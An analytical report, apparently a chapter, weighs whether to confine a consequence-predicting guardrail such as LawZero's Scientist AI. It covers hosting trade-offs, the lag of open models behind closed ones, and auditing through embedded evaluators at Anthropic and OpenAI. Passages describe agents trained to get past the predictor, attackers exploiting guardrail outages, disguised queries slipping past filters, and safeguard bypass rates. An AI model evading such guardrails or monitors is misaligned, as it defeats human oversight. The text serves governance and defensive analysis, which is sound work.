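Central services and local copies are more evenly matched on reliability. A central service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and every customer loses it at once. An attacker who knew that agents carry on unchecked when it fails could take it down. A local copy keeps working when the internet connection fails, but each hospital has to maintain its own, and some will run old versions for months. The owner of a central service can correct a dangerous mistake for every customer in an afternoon, but can also introduce one just as quickly.

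The companies that make the agents could host the predictor instead. The leading developers already protect their own weights, and they would need only a handful of copies between them. If three sites each have the same 1% annual risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 3%. But a developer with its own copy could train an agent against the predictor, deliberately or not, and end up with an agent that is good at getting past the predictor when it serves as a guardrail.

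For the hospital, a central service with two or three sites is probably the best choice. Its seven proposals a day can wait for a slow connection, and if the service is unreachable, the scaffold can send every change to the engineer on duty. An outage would be more disruptive for a coding agent that needs a verdict every few seconds. Its owner might prefer a small local predictor for routine commands and use the central one only for the rest, since a thief would gain less from a model that can predict only which commands tend to break a build.

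## Does hiding the predictor help when its base model is public?

Guarding the predictor's weights stops attackers from copying it, but they may be able to build something nearly as good. Many strong language models are open, meaning that their developers publish the weights, and anyone can download one, train it further and use it to make forecasts. Hiding the predictor then denies attackers only its advantage over the best substitute they could build.

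Suppose an attacker choosing from a list of plans picks a workable one 30% of the time without forecasts, 60% of the time with a tuned open model, and 80% of the time with the hidden predictor (all three figures are invented). The predictor would add 50 percentage points over having no forecasts, but the attacker can get 30 of those from the open model. Hiding the predictor therefore removes at most the remaining 20 points, which are its marginal uplift.

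Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, propose judging the risk of misuse in three stages: whether a system can do a harmful task at all, how well it does it, and whether people use it that way. The second stage includes marginal uplift, which is how much the system improves on other methods. They also suggest leaving a safety margin for later gains from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning could also improve an open model that someone uses in place of the hidden predictor, so comparing the predictor with the open model as published would exaggerate what hiding achieves.

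Hiding the predictor matters most for long plans that an attacker can try only once. Suppose a plan works only if five choices in a row are right, and the open model gets each choice right 60% of the time and the hidden predictor 80%. The open model then gets all five right about 8% of the time and the hidden predictor 33%. The 20-point difference matters less if failures do the attacker little harm and nobody notices them, because the attacker can try again. With the same percentages for each attempt, three independent attempts succeed at least once 94% of the time with the open model and 99% with the hidden predictor, a gap of under six points.

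### Where the difference comes from

How much hiding the predictor helps depends partly on whether LawZero adapts an existing language model or trains a new one from scratch. According to TRT World, Bengio said in 2025 that LawZero would start from open-source models to demonstrate the method, so that donors, governments or AI companies would then pay for training on the scale of the leading models. An attacker could download the same open-source weights, but would have no such starting point if LawZero trained a model from scratch.

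The predictor's advantage over a substitute has several parts, and some are much easier to reproduce than others.

| Part of the advantage | What an outsider could do | How well hiding protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Follow the published method | Poorly, once the method is public |
| Specialised or restricted data | Collect similar records or do without | Well, while the data stay private |
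| Calibration | Correct the substitute's numbers using questions with known answers | Hardly at all |
| Reasoning procedure | Write similar code around an open model | Poorly |
| Computing power | Rent it or use a smaller model | Well against amateurs, poorly against rich groups |

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his approach changes only the training objective and how developers process the data, while the raw data and most of the tools stay the same. This makes the approach attractive to AI companies but also easier to imitate. Bengio and colleagues add that the training objective has a single best solution, which a model should get closer to with more computing power. If so, two teams that trained on the same data with enough computing power would end up with similar forecasts, and secrecy would protect little more than a head start. An imitator would still have to work out how to process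 the data, because LawZero has not published an algorithm for that.

Specialised data could give the predictor a more lasting advantage. A company that uses its predictor to protect 200 hospitals sees what happened after each patch, and an outsider can't download those records or get them by waiting for a better open model. However, the records would mostly improve forecasts about hospital systems. On toxins, the predictor would probably have learned from much the same published text as other models.

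A predictor is well calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A guardrail needs calibration to apply its threshold, but an attacker who only ranks plans does not. An attacker who does need accurate probabilities may be able to correct the substitute using a few hundred questions with known answers. For instance, if events it rates at 90% happen 70% of the time, the attacker can read 90% as 70%.

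The predictor might also estimate how reliable each forecast is, which is harder to imitate. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI would put a confidence interval around each probability and could reject questions that it can't answer reliably. A good confidence interval would help an attacker avoid some of the plans that the model overrates.

Less of the reasoning procedure can be hidden, because LawZero has publicly described its Explainer and current language models already write out their reasoning before they answer. An outsider could use ordinary code to ask an open model for supporting statements, feed them back to the model and average several forecasts.

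Well-funded groups can run stronger open models than amateurs can because they have more computing power. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* summarises a Mozilla report on open models. The open model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's setup for running it lists 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it. An amateur with one chip would therefore have a much weaker substitute for the hidden predictor than comparisons of the best models suggest.

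The amateur could instead pay a company to run a large open model, though that company could log the questions. The price would hardly deter anyone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a test run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those rates, a planning loop of 50 queries of 10,000 tokens each would cost at most 23 cents.

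### What further training adds

Published work suggests that further training can make a small model much better at forecasting. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from a prediction market. They gave it related news headlines and rewarded it for accuracy once the outcomes were known. It matched or beat OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model a few months earlier, and was much better calibrated. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained an even smaller open model on questions generated from news reports. They found that it matched much larger proprietary models, and they released the model, code and data.

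If the hidden predictor's advantage comes mainly from this kind of training, a small team could probably reproduce much of that advantage. But the news provides thousands of questions whose answers soon become public, while nobody publishes a comparable collection of successful and failed attacks. Neither study tested whether a model can distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

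Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested the effect of harmful fine-tuning by training the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The fine-tuned model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models of the time.

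OpenAI had an interest in this finding because it wanted to release gpt-oss, although few developers have put an open model through such a demanding test. The result suggests that fine-tuning can't easily make up for a weaker base model. A hidden predictor with a much stronger base model would keep some of its advantage even against a skilled imitator.

That advantage would shrink as better open models appeared. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, o3 scores 147.3 and the larger version of gpt-oss scores 140.8. Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, scores 148.2. Anyone could therefore download a model with about the same general ability as o3 nine months after o3's release, though the index doesn't measure biology or hacking separately.

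Developers can also make open models less useful to attackers by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of their data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Even 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text largely failed to restore the knowledge. Earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much training. The filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

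If developers filtered every open model this way, an imitator would have to start from a base that lacked some of the most dangerous knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can use the missing information if someone includes it in the question. Consequence prediction is especially vulnerable to this because every question already includes a description of the situation, and an attacker who has the right documents could add them there.

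Filtering also doesn't affect unfiltered models that people have already downloaded, and outsiders can rarely check whether a developer has filtered its training data. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases and that none came with the full account of its training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

### How long the advantage lasts

If an open model will eventually match the hidden predictor, secrecy only delays attackers. The best evidence on how long comes from comparing open models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average difference in ability was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

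AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. Still, if small differences in reliability multiply over many steps, we would expect a longer lag on a longer attack.

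Among newer estimates, Mozilla's September report puts open models' lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, then the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months before. In the most recent estimate, from December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released 64 days before Kimi's weights. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

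| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | September | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability, best open model | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

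These figures don't show a steady trend. AISI's cyber estimate has fallen from 6–10 months for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The methods also differ too much for a precise comparison. Open models may look closer than they are if their developers trained them on material that resembles public tests.

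Open models that lag closed ones by only a few months can also be much less capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but rated it significantly below the strongest closed US models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3. In April 2026, closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen, and AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat them.

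### What a delay is good for

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview shows how defenders can use a delay. Selected organisations received it in April 2026 and used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The authors work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer and has an interest in showing that restricted release worked. Barry's independent ranking at least supports their view that GLM-5.3 was unusually strong for an open model.

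Defenders benefited from those months because they had the model and attackers didn't. Outside defenders couldn't use a confined predictor to search for weaknesses. Its owner and customers could still act on the weaknesses it reveals, as the hospital's engineer could by fixing the laboratory's data feed. But if nobody uses the time to do this, hiding the predictor only delays attackers.

The delay also protects better against some attacks than others. A vendor may fix a software flaw within weeks, so a predictor hidden for five months can stay hidden until after the fix. Even short delays matter for software. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. But nobody can patch a toxin, so once an open model can tell a working recipe from a failing one, keeping a better predictor hidden no longer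 protects anyone from that recipe.

An owner who regularly improves the predictor might stay five months ahead indefinitely. That lead would help against attacks on networks whose defenders also keep improving, because attackers would face current defences with older forecasts. It wouldn't help with the toxin, where the attacker needs only a good enough forecast.

### Why the lag may be different for a predictor

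All of these estimates compare general language models or their hacking skills. None compares models that predict the consequences of actions, and AISI says its cyber results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. The lag varies between the subjects measured so far. Epoch AI put it at about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

The lag could be much shorter if the owner builds the predictor from an open model. An imitator then has the same base from the first day and is behind only by the time it takes to repeat the further training, which could be only weeks if the method is published. Whenever the owner moves to a newer open base, the imitator can do the same.

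It could also be longer. Open models improve quickly partly because so many companies want good chatbots and coding agents, and fewer may want a consequence predictor enough to train one and release it openly. Imitators would also have almost no answers to distil from a confined predictor. Private records of what happened after real actions would keep the predictor ahead in some subjects no matter how good open models became.

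The published lags also start from the day a closed model is released to the public. Raschka notes that companies may have had equally good models in private before then. A predictor made from an unreleased model would have that extra head start. If the company had kept its model private for three months, and open models caught up two months after its release, the predictor would have been ahead of every open model for five months.

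LawZero needs a capable guardrail, which complicates its choice of base model. Hiding a predictor built on an open model withholds the least from attackers, but such a predictor also starts a few months behind the closed agents it would check. Specialising in predicting harm might make up for this. If it doesn't, LawZero needs a stronger base, from a partner or from its own training, and hiding the predictor would then withhold more from attackers.

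### Is hiding the predictor mostly symbolic?

Sceptics can argue that secrecy gives the owner a false sense of safety. If outsiders can reproduce most of the predictor in a few months, serious attackers will do so, while honest researchers lose the chance to examine a safeguard that many agents depend on. The owner might also spend money on hiding forecasts when controls on materials or better backups would do more good, because they work whatever model the attacker has.

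The reply is that even a small reduction in risk can be worthwhile when the harm is severe. Suppose a group capable of a mass poisoning makes one serious attempt every ten years, and a success would kill 10,000 people. If hiding the predictor lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points for five months, it saves about 83 lives on average:

0.1 × 5/12 × 0.2 × 10,000 ≈ 83

With a difference of only 2 points, it would still save about eight. These figures are invented and apply only if the group doesn't wait for a better open model. If all groups can wait, the delay mostly postpones deaths rather than preventing them, unless the authorities use the time to find the groups or tighten controls on what they need.

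The sceptics are probably right that hiding a predictor doesn't help if the owner built it from an open model with a published method and public data. The case for secrecy is much better if the owner used a stronger private base model or years of private records. Most real predictors would fall in between, so the owner has to measure how much better its predictor is than one outsiders could build from public materials.

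An owner could test whether hiding the predictor helps by giving testers the best open models, a fixed budget and a month to build a substitute. The substitute and the hidden predictor would then choose from the same sets of candidate plans, such as changes to a simulated hospital network. The testers would run the chosen plans and compare how often each model picked one that worked. A test of average accuracy could miss this difference, because a model may be right about thousands of routine changes and still choose badly among the few promising attacks.

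The test budget should vary, since an amateur with $1,000 and a state with $10 million would build different substitutes. The testers should also try supplying relevant documents with each question, because O'Brien and colleagues showed how much performance that can restore. The owner would have to repeat the test whenever a much better open model came out, perhaps every few months.

The testers would need about 80 sets of plans for each model to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from an 80% one. They would need about 6,500 to distinguish 78% from 80%, or somewhat fewer if both models choose from the same sets. A small test could therefore show that secrecy protects a lot, but it couldn't rule out the small differences that matter for the most severe harms.

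Independent testers would make the result more credible, since the owner may want to justify keeping the predictor hidden. Two government bodies, AISI and CAISI, have some relevant experience, having assessed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities while its developer was still preparing to publish the weights. But outside testers would need to query the hidden predictor, so more people would have that access. The owner could limit this by running the testers' questions itself and returning only the plans that the predictor chose.

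This kind of test works for computer networks because the testers can simulate an attack and see the outcome. They can't safely find out which toxin recipes work, so they would have to compare the models on harmless chemistry and assume the difference is about the same for toxins. That assumption could be badly wrong if only one of the models was trained on restricted toxin data.

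## What is lost when outsiders cannot query the predictor?

Confinement prevents a poisoner from querying the predictor, but it also excludes outside testers who could measure how well secrecy works. Medical researchers and flood planners lose access too, as does any patient who wants to know why the guardrail allowed the change that delayed their test results.

### Uses outside the guardrail

Of the three uses that the 2025 proposal lists for Scientist AI, only the guardrail remains possible if the predictor is confined. A guardrail that prevented one catastrophe could be worth more than the other two uses together. But Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to speed up science dramatically, in areas such as healthcare, and a confined predictor would contribute nothing to that.

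A doctor, for example, might ask which of three explanations for a drug's side effect best fits the trial results, or which experiment would tell them apart. The hospital's templates only allow questions about whether a maintenance job would cause one of four harms, so the doctor couldn't use them.

The owner could recover some of the value outsiders lose by releasing separate models. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a general Scientist AI to train models limited to one field of science. The owner could release a narrow model for drug side effects and keep the general predictor confined, though Bengio and colleagues don't measure how much ability the narrow model would keep.

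The third use is harder to replace. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help researchers find out whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely and, if so, how. They want a trustworthy system for this work because an untrusted agent might hide a back door in its code. Under confinement, safety researchers elsewhere would have to do without that help or rely on agents they trust less.

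Other organisations also lose help with their own safety planning. An AI developer might want to use the predictor to find dangerous edge cases while an agent is still in training, which is one of the possible uses Bengio and colleagues list. A city might want to know which of two evacuation routes is more likely to jam in a flood. Even if outsiders could query the predictor, the 2025 proposal would withhold predictions that could improperly influence events such as elections.

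People affected by a verdict also lose the chance to question the forecast behind it. Suppose the scaffold allows a patch that cuts off test results for six hours, and a patient gets the wrong treatment. The logged forecast was 1 in 20,000. To find out whether the hospital should have foreseen the outage, the family might ask what the forecast would have been with an up-to-date inventory, but they can't put a new question to a confined predictor. A software vendor whose patch the guardrail keeps blocking has the same problem.

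The engineer's one-page explanation may not settle such disputes. Bengio and colleagues consider human understanding of why the system reaches its conclusions a core safety requirement, but they expect some forecasts to be hard to interpret without follow-up questions. An independent complaints officer could ask those questions on the family's behalf and report the answers in general terms. The officer would have to be careful, because an attacker could cause a small outage and then complain about it to learn more from the answers.

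### Checking the predictor from outside

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models through external interfaces before deployment. A confined predictor has no such interface, so only its owner could test it. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, criticised this kind of self-testing at a 2024 workshop, objecting that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as quoted in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

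A hospital can't check the forecasts with its own records alone. To show with 95% confidence that a type of job fails no more than once in 100,000 times, it would need about 300,000 such jobs without a failure. At 200 jobs a month, that would take 125 years. The predictor's owner could pool the records of 200 hospitals and have enough in under eight months, so everyone else depends on the owner's figures.

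Those figures could be accurate overall even if the predictor is biased. Suppose its owner also sells hospital software, and 100,000 jobs go ahead, each with a forecast 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. If 100 of them fail, the predictor looks perfectly calibrated. But 81 of those failures might come from 90,000 jobs on other companies' software, and 19 from 10,000 jobs on the owner's. The owner's patches would then fail about twice as often as forecast. An outsider who could query the predictor might find this by describing the same patch under two vendors' names and comparing the forecasts.

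Outsiders might also notice harms that the predictor's theories don't cover. Bengio and colleagues compare training to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, since the mapmaker can never be sure of having found every mountain. They propose giving the system every existing scientific theory, which would help, but a laboratory technician may know something about a blood analyser that nobody has written down. A confidence interval may not reveal the gap, because it can be narrow and wrong when the predictor's theories leave out a cause.

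### Blocked actions have no outcomes

Even the owner cannot check forecasts for actions that never happen. Suppose the hospitals' agents propose 10,000 jobs. The scaffold allows 9,000 of them because the predictor gives each a 0.1% chance of causing an interruption, and blocks the other 1,000 because it gives each a 20% chance. The table compares an accurate predictor with one that greatly exaggerates the higher risks.

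| | Interruptions from the 9,000 allowed jobs | Interruptions the 1,000 blocked jobs would have caused | Harmless jobs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictor | 9 | 200 | 800 |
| Predictor that exaggerates | 9 | 10 | 990 |

The hospitals' records would show nine interruptions and 1,000 blocked jobs in both cases. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the cases differ only in jobs that nobody carried out.

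Engineers sometimes overrule a block, which shows how some blocked jobs turn out, but they tend to approve the jobs they think are safe. If they approve 100 of 1,000 blocked jobs and two fail, the other 900 might still be much riskier.

Testing a random sample on a copy of the network, as suggested earlier, works better. Out of 100 blocked jobs, about 20 would fail if the predictions were accurate and about one if they were exaggerated. Running the same 100 jobs on the real network would also show which is true, but could cause up to 20 real interruptions.

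Hospitals that don't use the guardrail sometimes make risky changes, and their records show what happened. If outsiders could query the predictor, a researcher could also give it 1,000 of those changes, all made after its training data ended, and compare its forecasts with the outcomes. The comparison would be imperfect, since those hospitals presumably had reasons to think the changes were safe, but it would include risks that a guardrail normally blocks.

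Missing outcomes also make the owner less likely to be caught for some kinds of bias. If the predictor underestimates the risk of the owner's patches, the failures eventually appear in the records, but if it exaggerates the risk of a competitor's patches, the scaffold blocks them and no contrary evidence appears. Even when the owner is honest, complaints will tend to push the guardrail towards blocking too much, because people complain about outages from wrongly allowed jobs but usually don't notice wrongly blocked ones.

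### When one organisation alone can see ahead

An owner that ignores its own rule confining the predictor to oversight could gain a great deal of power, even without the deliberate misuse by leaders discussed earlier. For example, suppose 200 hospitals each buy insurance against a $1 million outage. Insurers know only that the average risk is 10% a year, so they charge each hospital about $100,000. The predictor's owner knows that 150 of the hospitals have a 4% risk and the other 50 a 28% risk.

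The owner could insure the 150 safer hospitals for $70,000 each. It would expect to pay out $40,000 per hospital, for a total profit of $4.5 million a year. The other insurers would be left with hospitals that cost them $280,000 each. None of the owner's questions to the predictor would look like preparation for an attack.

The same advantage would apply in politics. A company that could foresee the effects of a proposed regulation would know which clauses to fight and which to concede, while the regulator would have to guess. The company could also claim that the predictor had forecast outages under the rule, and nobody outside could check. Each advantage might be modest, but the money and influence gained from one would help the company win the next.

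In principle, confinement prevents all this, because it forbids the owner's questions too. But outsiders can't see whether the owner obeys the rule, so they would have to trust the organisation that has the most to gain from breaking it.

Open access would remove the monopoly, and in the insurance example it would probably help, since every insurer and hospital could see the same risks. But it would also help everyone who wants to cause an outage. It would not make people equally powerful either, because a rich company can act on far more forecasts than a small charity can. An owner can open a confined predictor later, but nobody can take back forecasts that an open one has already given.

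For questions about insurance or regulation, the shared access that Forethought recommends could be limited to the relevant public authority, which would get the same forecasts as the owner. This would give a second organisation unusual foresight, but that organisation would usually answer to a legislature or a court.

### What partial remedies can establish

Several arrangements would give outsiders some assurance without opening the predictor to everyone.

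| Remedy | What it reveals | What it can establish | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside the company | Potentially any forecast, to a few people | Calibration, bias, and whether staff obey the confinement | The public must trust the auditors and their terms |
| Sealed test sets | Scores for groups of questions | Calibration and some blind spots | Subjects without known outcomes |
| Published calibration statistics | Totals for each type of job | Changes in accuracy, if the figures are honest | Blocked jobs |
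| Delayed release of records | Old forecasts and verdicts | Whether earlier statistics were correct | The current version |
| Public version for harmless subjects | Forecasts on those subjects | Whether the method works there | Accuracy on serious harms |

An outside body would build a sealed test set from perhaps 5,000 past changes with known outcomes. The owner would run the predictor on them in a secure room and return only scores for groups of several hundred, because scores for single questions would effectively let outsiders query the predictor. The testers would also need proof that the owner hadn't substituted a fairer model. They could, for example, compare a fingerprint of the tested weights with one from the live server. If the owner could read the test set, it would work only once, because the owner could train the next version on the answers.

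Published statistics are the easiest remedy to provide and the easiest to manipulate. They should at least include separate figures for the owner's products and other companies' products, along with the number of jobs the guardrail blocked. Releasing the records two years later would let anyone recompute the figures. The owner could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each month's log immediately, so that any change made before release would be detectable. Old forecasts about a hospital might still help an attacker if the hospital never fixed the weakness, and forecasts about toxins might never be safe to release.

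A public version should be a separate narrow model, because users could still get disguised questions past a filter on the general predictor, like the earlier one about the toxin recipe. But good results on train delays, for example, would reveal little about accuracy on hospital outages. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative beyond the settings tested.

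Auditors inside the company could find out the most, because they could ask the predictor new questions, read the logs and look for queries that bypassed the scaffold. They would also have access to dangerous forecasts, so the controls on staff should apply to them too.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. These commitments show what the owner of a confined consequence predictor might accept, though neither company offered to open one.

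Within a week, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The choice is hard to reconcile with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published the same day, which calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group.

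The right to publish caused more disagreement. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the reports' full text.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work with much stronger rights. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity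 non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people. The owner of a confined predictor would have the same reason for using auditors. Anthropic also compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks (reported in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic chose its own evaluators.

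OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two evaluators at OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Size or length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to internal risk assessors, but no customer data or model architecture | Narrow redactions, no veto |
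| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and staff | Redactions, and limits on using what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A few models and selected internal tests | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and that it may publicly explain the limits of its work. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Goodfire's work as help with debugging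 and alignment.

Critics objected that this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also concludes that OpenAI has not met the pledge, though it welcomes the programme and the choice of partners.

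The critics seem right about access. Transluce, the evaluator, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will at least report which requests OpenAI refused and give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Two of these terms would seriously hinder audits of a confined predictor. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, and a predictor that outsiders can't query could easily count as one. METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data, but a predictor's auditors would need hospitals' records of what happened after each change. Without those records, the auditors could read every forecast and still not know which were right.

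Evaluators may also soften their reports to keep their access. When METR and Redwood researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. Reuters reports that the researchers also edited the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from the company. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents, and that this had influenced their decisions.

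Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims. For example, a predictor's owner could claim that when the predictor forecasts a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, no more than 2 in 1,000 jobs fail, both for the owner's software and for everyone else's. Auditors could then try to disprove that claim. GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, which would suit a predictor that its owner regularly retrains, because a six-week visit could miss a bias introduced in the next version.

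All of this remains voluntary. The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to independent outside evaluation but does not specify how that evaluation should work. By early December Amodei had published a second essay, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197* as a five-part plan for legislation. CIO Dive reported in May that an AI bill in Illinois was awaiting the governor's signature. A legal duty to admit auditors would help with a confined predictor only if it covered systems that the public never uses and gave the auditors access to customers' outcome records.
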